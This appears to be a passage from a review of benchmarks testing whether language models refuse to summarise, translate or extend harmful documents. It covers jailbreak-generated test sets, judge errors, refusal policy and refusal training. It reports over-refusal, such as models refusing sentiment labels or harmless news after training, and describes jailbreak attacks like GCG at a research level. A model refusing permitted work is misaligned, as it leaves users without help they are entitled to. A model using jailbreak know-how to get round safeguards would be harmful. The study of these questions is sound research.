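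The prompts changed the models' threshold for refusing (c) more than their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′). Average c was 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models were more willing to refuse under the second kind. At a d′ of 2.4, close to the overall average, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

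More detailed prompts also made the models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably improve discriminability. The choice of priority had some effect on discriminability. Average d′ was 2.46 for prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 for prompts that stressed evidence, though the direction of such differences varied between models.

Chu and colleagues told models to check a text for safety before translating it, but tested this instruction only on hateful texts. The instruction may likewise have shifted the models' threshold for judging a text unsafe more than it improved their ability to tell safe texts from unsafe ones.

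There is much less evidence on frontier models. The ten open models received 850 requests each, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 in this analysis because of the cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, 20 safe and eight unsafe. The main pattern held, but 28 requests are too few to rank the models with any confidence. With the standard correction for rates of exactly 0 or 1, a model that made no mistakes in a single pass through those requests would have a d′ of about 3.6, and complying with one unsafe request would lower it to about 2.9. Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled several wordings of each prompt, which makes the estimates steadier but adds no new requests.

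Their analysis also counts safe help and clarifying questions as non-refusals. Because d′ measures how well a model's refusals track harm, a model that recognises a dangerous request but responds with a harmless alternative gets no credit for recognising it.

### Choosing and scoring benign controls

The value of d′ depends on the control documents. Almost any model could tell a bomb-making manual from a gardening guide, so easy controls would give almost every model a high d′. XSTest, one of the test sets that Gupta and Tanwisuth used, includes safe requests that sound dangerous. A document test could likewise pair a guide to tax fraud with both a news report about a fraud trial and a guide to filing an honest return.

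The judge's mistakes affect d′. A model that refuses 98% of harmful documents and 2% of harmless ones has a d′ of 4.1. If the judge mislabels 5% of the responses at random, the measured value falls to about 3.0. Such errors hide differences between good models.

Scoring errors that depend on a document's content can make a model appear to distinguish harmful documents from harmless ones when it does not. For example, if a model summarises 100 fraud guides and 100 honest tax guides without refusing any, the word "illegal" might appear in 30 summaries of the fraud guides and 2 of the others. A phrase list that includes "illegal" would count those summaries as refusals, giving the model a d′ of about 1.5 when its true value is zero. Testers can catch this by having people label a sample of responses to both kinds of document, and by reporting the judge's errors separately for each kind and each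 task.

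## What are the limits of documents made this way?

Accurate scoring can't make up for weaknesses in the documents. Two small models from 2023 wrote all of Fu and colleagues' documents in response to a repetitive list of requests. Some of the resulting problems matter much less than others, and testers could fix several with little effort.

### Repeated and impossible requests

The 520 requests in AdvBench cover far fewer than 520 subjects. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions. If those requests produced the average number of documents, the full set contains about 320 texts on making bombs.

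In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the repetition more systematically by comparing every pair of requests. They counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other reached a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of requests were near-identical to another, and at 0.99, over 11% were almost exact copies. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

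The 11% figure, about 57 requests, counts only those with no near-duplicate. AdvBench covers more subjects than that, because each group of near-identical requests still covers one. If all the duplicates came in pairs, there would be about 290 distinct requests. Larger groups would make the number smaller.

The comparison with maths problems may also exaggerate the repetition. Many AdvBench requests open with the same stock phrasing, such as a request for a tutorial, which could make requests about different crimes look alike. Maths problems usually each have their own story. Still, the 24 bomb requests are clearly repetitive.

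Other requests make little sense. Souly and colleagues mention one whose writer seems to have assumed that eco-terrorists set out to damage the environment. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) gives the example of a request for a music video, which a text-only model can't make.

Impossible requests are a bigger problem for comparing attacks than for making documents. An attack cannot really succeed on the music video request, because the source model cannot make a video. But the model will still write something, perhaps a script for the video, and a target model can summarise that script like any other text. Someone would have to read the script to find out whether it is harmful.

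Testers could start from better lists. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 distinct harmful requests that a text model can fulfil, only 18 of them from AdvBench. Souly and colleagues compiled 313 requests, took about a tenth of them from AdvBench, and checked that the major developers' latest models refused them all. But these lists are shorter, and even if all 313 requests were independent, the margin of error for a rate near 50% would be about 5.5 percentage points.

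The list by Chao and colleagues also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. One pair is a request for a plan for a fake charity and a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. A source model could answer both, giving testers a harmful document and a benign control in a similar style. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so people would need to check the resulting texts.

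### How much information the documents provide

The full set has 13.4 documents per request on average, and documents from the same request are not independent tests. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent documents that would give equally precise results:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of documents, m is the number per request, and r is the correlation between the target model's responses to documents from the same request. If r is 0, those responses are no more alike than responses to documents from different requests. If r is 1, the model responds the same way to every document from a given request.

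If r is 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 12.4 × 0.2, or 3.48, and the 6,985 documents are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. If r is 0.5, the divisor is 7.2 and they are equivalent to about 970.

| Correlation, r | Effective sample size | Margin of error for a rate near 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,985 | 1.1 points |
| 0.2 | About 2,000 | 2.0 points |
| 0.5 | About 970 | 2.9 points |
| 1 | About 520 | 3.9 points |

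The formula assumes that every request yielded the same number of documents, and uneven numbers reduce the effective sample size. If half the requests yielded 20 documents each and the other half about seven, it would be just under 800 at r = 0.5. Near-duplicate requests reduce it further. With 290 distinct requests and a correlation of 1, the margin of error would be about five points.

Llama2-7B's gap of more than 18 points between summarising and translating the full set holds despite these limits. Smaller differences are less reliable, such as the gap of about three points between judging sentiment and restoring capital letters.

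Fu and colleagues drew the 1,000 documents of the Diverse-Topic set from separate clusters to reduce repetition. If those documents covered the 520 requests evenly, their effective sample size at r = 0.5 would be about 680. Clustering would then have reduced the number of documents by 86% but the effective sample size by only about 30%. At r = 0.2, the effective sample size would have fallen by more, from about 2,000 to 840.

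Clustering therefore reduces the work of testing but doesn't make the test more precise. It should also stop the requests with the most documents from dominating the results, though imperfectly, because it groups documents by text rather than by request. A request with varied documents could still fill many clusters, and two requests with similar documents could share one, which is an improvement if the requests were near-duplicates.

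A better remedy is to keep all the documents and give each request equal weight. A tester can estimate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole requests, with all their documents, and measuring how much the result varies. This requires only a record of which request produced each document, which would also let the tester estimate r.

### What the attack and the source models select

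The set contains only texts that one attack got from two models. If the attack kept failing on a request, the set has few or no documents for it. The set may therefore under-represent the material that the source models were most likely to refuse to write. Target models might refuse that material more often than they refuse the documents in the set.

Using Vicuna-7B as a source model causes a different problem. Vicuna processes almost any harmful document, so its texts count as safety-sensitive only if it reliably refuses to write them when asked plainly.

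In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Vicuna-7B and Llama2-7B 50 AdvBench requests, chosen to avoid near-duplicates, without any attack. Fifteen of Vicuna's replies (30%) contained no refusal phrase, and a language model judged 12 of its replies to be useful answers. All of Llama2's replies contained a refusal phrase, and none was judged useful. With only 50 requests, the margin of error for Vicuna's 30% is about 13 points, and Fu and colleagues may have used a different version of the model.

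If Vicuna wrote half of the 6,985 documents and would have answered 30% of its requests without an attack, about 1,050 documents, or 15% of the set, would not meet the definition.

The attack's special advantage is that the same model first refuses a request and then writes the text, but only the documents from Llama2 clearly have this advantage. Llama2 refused the requests even where Vicuna did not, so a safety-trained model would probably refuse to write the texts that Vicuna wrote freely. A tester can confirm this by putting each request to Llama2. This is a reasonable fix, but if a refusal from a second model is enough, the attack is unnecessary, because a tester could have an uncensored model write the documents and then check that a safety-trained model refuses the requests.

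Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama2 sometimes answers a request it has refused if someone asks often enough. Testers should therefore record how many times they asked and how often the model refused.

The documents also reflect the writing styles of two models. This may not matter much, because Chu and colleagues found that target models treated harmful forum posts and a model's rewrites of them about equally. But that finding may not hold for long guides. Llama2-7B was also tested on documents it had written itself, and might treat its own prose differently. Reporting the results separately for each source model would show whether either factor made a difference.

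### Are the documents accurate enough to be dangerous?

Research on jailbroken answers suggests that many of the documents are poor guides to what they describe. Souly and colleagues designed a score, StrongREJECT, for how much an answer would help someone who wanted to do harm:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it did not. A judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, and both ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing scores 0, though a check for refusal phrases would count it as a success. Most of the 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues tested did not produce high-quality answers, and the scores were usually well below what earlier papers had suggested.

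They also tested whether the attacks make answers worse. They applied the attacks to harmful requests and gave these to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so any loss of quality had to come from the attack. The attacks that worked best against other models' refusals tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

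The closest evidence on Fu and colleagues' documents comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran GCG against the same two source models. The attack succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and 34% of those to Llama2 when success was judged by refusal phrases. The rates fell to 34% and 18% when another language model judged the responses using the StrongREJECT instructions. If Fu and colleagues' documents are similar, perhaps half or fewer are useful answers.

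That estimate is rough because nobody has validated this judge on these answers, and the filter for repetitive texts probably removed some of the worst documents. The score also measures whether an answer is specific and convincing, not whether it is true, so a detailed and confident guide to tax fraud could score highly even if it is wrong.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured accuracy directly. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. Their measure is the share of the model's original accuracy that the attack destroys:

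jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally got 93.9% of the school maths problems right. A tax of 91%, the highest in that experiment, would leave it with about 8.5% right, counting only the questions it answered under attack.

Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, and the size of the drop had no clear relation to how often an attack worked. Bad results for other attacks therefore don't show that GCG produces bad documents. The largest drops came from attacks that substantially changed the instructions, whereas GCG leaves the original request intact.

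Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the average loss in Anthropic's Claude models fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for the much more capable Opus 4.6. The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement, since many of the attacks on Claude disguised the request in ways that weaker models struggled to decode.

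The Claude study covers one family of models and uses harmless multiple-choice questions, so it is only indirect evidence about long harmful documents. Still, a tester who remade the set with a newer source model would probably get more accurate documents, which would also be more dangerous to store and share.

The source models' limited knowledge may cause as many errors in the existing documents as the attack does. Llama 3.1 8B is newer than either source model, yet it answered only 69.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly without any attack. A longer guide is also more likely to contain an error. If each of ten steps independently has a 90% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time.

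Some errors matter more than others for a safety test. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* that many apparent jailbreaks are really hallucinations of several kinds. Some answers get facts wrong, such as explosives instructions with a false figure that older judges accepted. Others drift off the subject or become incoherent, which can happen when GCG adds garbled text to a request. A few argue against the harm they were supposed to promote.

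A guide with factual errors is still recognisable as harmful, but a text that condemns hatred is not. A target model does nothing wrong by summarising such a text, but the test would count the summary as a safety failure.

People could estimate what share of the documents are harmless by reading one from each of 200 requests. The margin of error would be at most about seven percentage points. The readers would not need specialist knowledge to identify harmless documents, but they would need it to check the accuracy of harmful ones.

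### How closely the documents resemble real ones

A real user might ask for a summary of a chat log, a chapter of a thriller or a letter left as evidence. Such documents often mix harmful and harmless material, and the harmful part may come well into the text.

Documents produced by attacks are probably easier to recognise as harmful than those from real users. GCG pushes the source model to begin by restating the request, so unless Fu and colleagues removed these openings, the first line of a guide to tax fraud identifies it as one. Target models might therefore refuse such a guide more often than an equally harmful document from a real user.

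The tests also leave out the circumstances in which people share documents. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate datasets for provoking failures in language models. They concluded that practitioners tend to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user when they think about risk. A test that consists of a document and a one-line instruction leaves out all three. The target model has no information about who is asking or why, and no earlier conversation from which to infer it.

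The best defence of artificial documents is that comparing tasks doesn't require realistic ones. If Llama2 summarises a text but refuses to translate it, the difference is informative wherever the text came from. But the refusal rates don't apply to the harmful documents that real users supply.

The web pages that Lu and colleagues collected are closer to real documents, but many are not harmful in themselves. Testers could add a small set of harmful documents written by people and check whether the tasks rank in the same order as they do with the generated documents.

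### Ageing and leakage

Developers have changed their rules since 2023, while the documents have stayed the same. Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses of its models, and warn that such changes could make a list of forbidden requests out of date. This is not yet a serious problem for AdvBench, since current models still give very few unsafe answers to its requests. Testers can check whether the requests are out of date by giving them to a current model before each round of tests.

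Leakage into training data is harder to rule out. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and a developer could train a model to refuse its requests or documents like those made from them. The model might then refuse the test documents and still process new ones that are just as harmful.

Developers seem to pay attention to public attack material. Souly and colleagues found that two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the newer GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. They suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against GCG. Chao and colleagues offer their collection of attacks partly as training material for defences. Two months after the preliminary release of their benchmark, they listed Google's Gemini 1.5 team among its users, though a team can use a benchmark without training on it.

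A tester could check for leakage by making new documents after the target model's release, with the same subjects, source models and lengths as the old ones. If the target model refuses the old documents much more often than the new ones, it has probably learned to recognise the old documents or their requests.

### Open release or restricted access

Fu and colleagues say their documents are intended solely for research and will be made available to researchers "upon their acknowledgment", which presumably means after the researchers accept some conditions. Restricting access makes misuse less likely and helps keep the documents out of training data, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how many documents came from Vicuna or how many are harmless.

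Chao and colleagues argue for publishing both the attacks and the models' responses, as their collection does. They believe that researchers can't reproduce results when others withhold this material, and that defenders can learn from it. Their argument is stronger for publishing attacks than for publishing documents. Developers can train a new model to resist a published attack, but once someone has an accurate guide to poisoning, developers can't make it less useful to them. An inaccurate guide is less useful to a criminal, but it could still injure someone who tries to follow it.

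Souly and colleagues avoided much of this conflict by choosing questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so publishing a model's answers would reveal little that was hard to find. A tester could make documents from such questions and release them openly. The set would lack specialist material, such as advanced weapons knowledge, where a failure to refuse could do the most damage. The tester could keep documents containing that material under restricted access.

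Even for restricted documents, researchers can publish a table that gives each document's request, source model and length, and whether each target model refused it. Outsiders could then calculate the effective sample size and compare the two source models without seeing any harmful text.

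## When should a model refuse to process a harmful document?

The tests by Fu and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues treat refusing a harmful document as the safe response, but whether models ought to refuse is contested. Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it meets harmful material. OpenAI (2025), in its published rules for its models, takes nearly the opposite view of translating, summarising or classifying text that the user has supplied.

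### The case for refusal

Chu and colleagues first argue from professional conduct. They say the translators' code mentioned earlier requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession, and give material on weapon production as an example. They expect a conscientious person to stop the job and report it, but ask models only to recognise the material and stop.

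The analogy has limits. The code applies only to members of one association, and a human translator can find out who the client is and take the job if the client is a court. A model often has only a text and a one-line instruction. One could argue that this lack of context calls for more caution, or that it leaves the model with no grounds for suspicion.

The second argument is legal. Chu and colleagues cite the case of Mehanna, who was convicted in the United States of providing material support to Al Qaeda. By their account, his conduct included translating extremist books and videos into English for a website. The case shows that translation can be part of a crime, but the crime was supporting a terrorist organisation. A court interpreter could translate the same books for a trial without supporting that organisation.

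The third argument is that a translation can bring a harmful text to new readers. This argument is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on comparing models with people. If an English text describes ways to bully someone, a French translation could help bullies in French-speaking communities who couldn't read the original, even if the user could.

### The case for doing the work

Many people have good reasons to work with harmful texts. Content moderators have to classify them, researchers and journalists summarise propaganda, and lawyers need translations of documents the other side has disclosed. A woman who receives a threatening letter in a language she can't read needs to know what it threatens. A model that refuses to translate it protects nobody and may put her in more danger.

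The threatening letter counts against Chu and colleagues' view that their texts were too severe for over-refusal to occur. Threatening harassment is one of their ten categories, with 46 texts, and the target of such a text has the best reason to want it translated. They accept that over-refusal could occur with milder material, such as an explanation of what a discriminatory term means.

OpenAI gives three reasons for letting its models do this work. The user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk. Other tools can translate, format or spell-check it without advanced AI. And the work has many legitimate uses, including content moderation.

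The first reason is weaker for translation than for the other tasks, because a person can have a text without being able to read it. The second reason partly makes up for this, since anyone can paste the text into an ordinary translation program.

A comparison of costs makes the disagreement clearer. Let p be the share of users who would misuse the output, h the extra harm that such a user could do with it, and b the loss to a legitimate user if the model refuses. Refusing does more good than harm when

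p × h > (1 − p) × b

If 1% of users would misuse a translation, refusing is justified only if the extra harm from each misuse is more than 99 times the loss to each legitimate user who is refused. That is easy to believe for a manual on nerve agents, but much harder for a guide to tax fraud.

OpenAI argues that h is close to zero because h includes only the harm that the model's help makes possible. According to the argument about new readers, h can be substantial for translation. Chu and colleagues measured neither h nor p. They acknowledge that real requests may differ from theirs in context and intent, and they did not set out to estimate how common misuse is.

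### What each task adds

The value of h depends heavily on the task. It is close to zero for labeling sentiment or restoring capital letters, and higher for translation, which reaches new readers. A summary of the guide to tax fraud would probably drop some detail, but it could make a rambling text easier to use. Extending the guide is the most dangerous of these tasks, because the model might add a missing step that the user could not have worked out.

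Chu and colleagues tried to measure how much harmful responses drew on the user's text. A small language model scored each response from 1 (ungrounded) to 5 (grounded in the source). Translations averaged 4.94 and summaries 4.96, as one would expect. Extensions averaged 4.84, which might mean they added almost nothing to the source.

But the score measures danger poorly. Advice on publicising a text averaged 4.65, though few of the texts can have contained publicity plans, so the scoring model probably gave high scores to responses that stayed on the subject. Adding one correct dose to a long poisoning guide would hardly change the score but could make the guide work. Extensions by GPT-5.2 averaged 4.14, the lowest of the nine models, perhaps because a more capable model has more to add.

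In another experiment, Chu and colleagues asked six models to write posts about a fictional character based on hateful texts. When the models had to rely on the user's text alone, the harmful response rate was 32 percentage points higher for GPT-4 Turbo and 23 points higher for Vicuna than when they could add their own knowledge. The two Llama models produced nothing harmful in either case.

The researchers conclude that models screen their own knowledge more strictly than material from users, and they consider this a weakness. OpenAI's rules would not permit the hateful posts either, but they are deliberately more lenient with a user's own text than with new material.

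### What developers' rules say

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, includes a rule on transforming restricted or sensitive content. Neither users nor developers can override it. Under this rule, models should carry out "limited requests to transform or analyze content" when users supply the text themselves, even if it is text the models would normally refuse to write. The listed tasks include translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, formatting and improving grammar.

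The permission has several limits:

- The model may use only what is in the user's text. It should not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details, or clarify or correct instructions for harmful or illicit activities.
- The user has to supply the text itself, so a title or a link is not enough.
- The model should not perform a forbidden action because someone describes it as a translation.
- OpenAI's other policies still apply, and a good cause such as research does not entitle anyone to new forbidden material.

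According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec, from February 2025, prohibited all transformations of sexual content involving minors.

OpenAI also tells its models to refuse when a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if they would otherwise give the same information. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius. The model should do the arithmetic if that is all the user says, but refuse if the user indicates that they want to build the bomb. If the purpose is unclear, the model should typically assume the best. It should never ask about the user's purpose to decide whether to refuse, though a careful human translator might.

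It is often hard to tell transforming a text from improving it. If one step in the fraud guide is garbled, a good translator works out what the author meant. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should apparently leave the step garbled. The two worked examples don't help with such cases. In one, the user wants a question about buying cannabis translated into German, and in the other, the user wants an alumni directory turned into a spreadsheet.

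The examples also don't settle what a model should do with a weapons manual. OpenAI has separately committed that its models should never facilitate the creation of biological or nuclear weapons, and translating a manual for making one would plausibly do that.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five central values, including harm minimisation and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes following relevant professional norms. Someone who agrees with Chu and colleagues could cite both values to support a translator's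 caution.

The change is probably smaller than it sounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions "philosophically and practically similar", with the most serious prohibitions unchanged, so the rule on transforming text has probably survived in some form. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases, which are common with harmful documents.

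Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgement, so a tester would find it harder to work out a single correct response to a request to translate a harmful document.

Models also do not always follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, describes significant gaps between developers' promises and their models' behaviour.

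These rules affect how to interpret the results for GPT-5.2. Chu and colleagues tested a version from December 2025, two months after OpenAI published the rule on transforming text. When GPT-5.2 faithfully translated a violent text, they would have counted it as a failure, even though the model may have been doing what OpenAI wanted.

This doesn't excuse all of its harmful responses. The permission doesn't cover extending a text or advising on how to publicise it. Texts about self-harm also come under OpenAI's rule against encouraging or enabling it.

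### Evidence of over-refusal

None of the main document tests measured how often models refuse legitimate work, because none gave the model a user with a stated legitimate purpose. Some existing results look different with such users in mind. For example, Llama2-7B refused to judge the sentiment of about four-fifths of the Diverse-Topic documents, and Fu and colleagues scored each refusal in the model's favour. But if a one-word label adds nothing dangerous, these were all over-refusals, and the model would have been nearly useless to a moderator sorting the same texts.

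There is less evidence about newer models. Chu and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the safer a version was with harmful documents, the lower it ranked in a public comparison of chatbots. They suggest a trade-off between safety and usefulness. But three versions can be ranked in only six orders, so this pattern would appear by chance one time in six. The public ranking also measures general performance, not refusals of legitimate work.

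A model can explain a harmful document without refusing or reproducing everything in it. Chu and colleagues print one response in which the model explains that a text uses racist slurs to demean people, and lists the slurs with most of their letters masked. Both the human label and the moderation service's label for this response were "harmless". A moderator or teacher could use the response, and it doesn't add to the abuse. The same approach wouldn't work for a toxicologist checking whether the doses in a poisoning guide are lethal, because the toxicologist needs the dangerous details.

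### One document, four tasks and two users

Suppose two people upload the same guide to tax fraud. One explains that she is a lawyer whose client bought and followed it. The other says he plans to follow it himself. Each asks the model to judge the guide's sentiment, summarise it, translate it, and extend it with more detailed steps.

The table applies OpenAI's 2025 rules and the position of Chu and colleagues to these requests. Neither source discusses this case, so both need some interpretation.

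| Task | Lawyer, under Chu and colleagues' position | Lawyer, under OpenAI's rules | Planner, under Chu and colleagues' position | Planner, under OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | Unclear | Comply | Unclear | Probably refuse |
| Summarising | Refuse | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |
| Translating | Refuse | Comply | Refuse | Refuse |
| Extending | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

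Under both positions, the model should refuse to extend the guide, even for the lawyer, because OpenAI makes no exception for good causes. It should also refuse to summarise or translate the guide for someone who has announced a plan to use it. The positions differ on whether the model should summarise or translate the guide for the lawyer, because Chu and colleagues consider the document's content, while OpenAI considers what the model would add to it.

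The first position leaves it unclear whether a model should classify the sentiment of a harmful document. Chu and colleagues define the risk as producing a harmful response, and a one-word label isn't harmful, but they also want models to stop processing harmful material. Under OpenAI's rules, the bomb example suggests that a model should refuse even a trivial service to the person planning fraud, although a sentiment label would hardly help him commit it.

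A user who announces a plan to commit a crime is an unusually easy case, since few criminals do this. The same user could claim to be a lawyer, and the model could not check. OpenAI partly accepts this problem. It notes that a model often lacks the context to identify misuse, and that the company may monitor or block users by other means.

The usual test doesn't indicate who is asking, so it resembles neither request. In that case, OpenAI's rules would generally have the model assume good intentions and translate the guide, while Chu and colleagues would have it refuse. The tests therefore focus on the cases where the two positions disagree most.

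### An expected response for each pair

Before running the test, a tester should decide how the model should respond to each pair of document and task. The right response depends on both. A model can reasonably label a fraud guide but refuse to extend it, and translating a fraud guide is different from translating instructions for a biological weapon.

The choice of which requests a model should refuse can reverse a ranking. Suppose a tester gives two models 100 fraud guides and requests all four tasks for each guide. Model A refuses all 400 requests, while Model B refuses only the 100 requests to extend a guide. Model A scores 100% and Model B 25% if the tester expects a refusal every time, but Model A scores 25% and Model B 100% if the tester expects a refusal only for extensions.

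Some pairs also need a third kind of expected response, besides complying or refusing. If a user asks for a translation of a note that expresses an intention to self-harm, the user may have written it. OpenAI wants its models to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk to the user's life, so it would be wrong to just refuse or just translate the note. However, a social worker who has found the same note could need the translation urgently.

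The Risk Analyzer that Lu and colleagues built for LongSafety already produces such descriptions for each instruction. When the instruction is harmless, whoever writes the description also has to read the document. Moderators, lawyers, translators and others who handle such texts at work would be well placed to write the descriptions, or at least to check them.

Some pairs would be contested, and the tester could report these separately and score them under each position. Scoring against a developer's own rules would show whether the model does what its developer promised, while scoring against a common standard would allow comparisons between developers and could show where the promised behaviour is too permissive or too strict.

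## Can training or filtering correct the weakness?

Training can make small models refuse more harmful documents, and filters catch more harm when they read a long text in sections. Both can also block harmless documents, and some of the studies did not measure how often.

### Training models to refuse

Fu and colleagues made the first attempt in *Cross-Task Defense*, their 2024 follow-up study. Each of their training examples consisted of a task instruction, a harmful document and a refusal. For instance, they paired a request to summarise the trespassing guide with a reply explaining why the model would not do it. They generated the refusals with Llama2-7B, using a system prompt to make it cautious, because they wanted replies that fitted each document rather than one stock refusal.

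A model trained only on refusals might learn to refuse everything, so they added 20,000 harmless instructions with helpful answers from Alpaca, a public dataset. Training then adjusts the model to increase this total:

Σ log p(answer | harmless instruction) + Σ log p(refusal | task instruction, harmful document)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the reply in the training data. The first sum covers the 20,000 harmless examples and the second covers between 10 and 2,000 refusals. With 500 refusals, only about 2.4% of the examples teach the model to refuse.

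Fu and colleagues trained Llama1-7B and Llama2-7B on refusals for one task at a time. They then tested each trained model on 100 harmful documents with the other four tasks. The table shows the average percentage of documents that the models still processed.

| Task in the training refusals | Llama1, 500 refusals | Llama1, 2,000 refusals | Llama2, 500 refusals | Llama2, 2,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
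| Summarising | 57.5 | 22.0 | 38.0 | 46.3 |
| Judging sentiment | 41.8 | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.3 |
| Translating | 36.3 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| Restoring capitals | 49.3 | 41.3 | 59.5 | 65.3 |
| Next sentence | 34.5 | 33.5 | 62.3 | 59.0 |

Training Llama2 on refusals to summarise carried over best to the other tasks. After 500 of these refusals, it processed 38.0% of the harmful documents on those tasks, compared with 93.5% after 10. For Llama1, training on summarising carried over best only with 2,000 refusals, and carried over worst with 500. Fu and colleagues nevertheless say that both models did best when trained on summarising, which they link to their earlier finding that summarising was the weakest task.

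The rows are not quite comparable, because each leaves out a different task. Llama2's results for summarising and translating, for example, share three of their four test tasks. If Llama2 had done equally well on those three, its rates on the fourth task in each would have to differ by about 65 points to explain the gap between 38.0% and 54.3%. That seems unlikely, so summarising probably does have an advantage for Llama2.

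Adding more refusals to the training data did not reliably help. When Fu and colleagues doubled the number of refusals to 1,000, Llama2's rate after training on summarising rose from 38.0% to 47.0%. The rise could be due to overfitting, or to chance, since the margin of error is at least five points.

The variety of training examples seems to have mattered more than the number for any one task. After training on 500 refusals to restore capitals, Llama2 still restored them in 75% of the harmful documents. When Fu and colleagues spread the 500 refusals evenly over all five tasks, the rate fell to 30%, even though only 100 of the examples involved capitals.

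These improvements look less impressive next to the original Llama2-7B, which in the 2023 tests processed an average of only 16% of the Diverse-Topic documents on the four tasks that the 38.0% figure covers. The 100 test documents come from the same set, yet Llama2 processed over 90% of them after training with 10 refusals. Fu and colleagues must have either started from a version without safety training or removed most of its safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless instructions. Their results show that a permissive model can learn to refuse harmful documents, but not that this method improves a model that already refuses most of them.

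### The cost for harmless documents

Fu and colleagues also tested the trained models on 100 news articles and 100 harmless texts from BeaverTails, the source of some of the harmful training documents. After training on 500 refusals, Llama1 refused about 80% of the news articles and about 30% of the harmless BeaverTails texts. Llama2 largely kept its usefulness.

Those figures for Llama1 apparently don't apply to every task. When Fu and colleagues trained and tested it on summarising, it refused only 8% of the BeaverTails texts and 18% of the news articles. Llama2 refused 7% and 3% of these texts and articles, respectively. Spreading the 500 refusals over five tasks had worked well for capitals, but it reduced the share of news articles that Llama1 summarised from 82% to 29%.

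The training mix may explain why Llama1 refused so many news articles. Alpaca consists mostly of short instructions, so nearly all the examples with a long document ended in a refusal. A model trained on this mix could learn to refuse long documents in general. Llama2 was trained on the same examples and mostly avoided the mistake, so the mix can't be the whole explanation.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a more general version of this problem. Harmful training requests also contain harmless wording, and a model can learn to refuse when that wording appears elsewhere. Their method accounts for these harmless cues during training, and they report a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. For document tasks, the obvious remedy is to add harmless documents of similar length to the training data, with the same instructions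 and the completed work.

Refusal training can also make models refuse much smaller requests. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes a reasoning model that refused to translate a swear word into Spanish after it was trained on direct refusals. The same training seriously reduced the model's reasoning ability.

### What an independent test would need

The test documents in *Cross-Task Defense* are not independent of the training documents. Many documents in both sets came from the same attacks on the same two source models, and there are about 13 documents for each request. Fu and colleagues do not say whether documents that answer the same request could appear in both sets.

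The overlap could be large. Suppose half of the training documents came from the attacks, and that Fu and colleagues picked them at random. With 500 refusals, about 37% of the test documents would then answer the same request as at least one training document. With 2,000 refusals, the share would be about 86%. A model could do well on such a test partly by recognising familiar subjects and phrasing.

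An independent test would use requests absent from the training data, along with documents from other sources, including some written by people. It would also need benign control documents on the same subjects, because news articles are too easy to distinguish from a criminal manual.

The documents should also include some longer than those used in training. Fu and colleagues limited each training example to 1,024 tokens, less than the average length of the documents the attacks produced, so they must have shortened or dropped many of the longer ones.

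### Training on much longer documents

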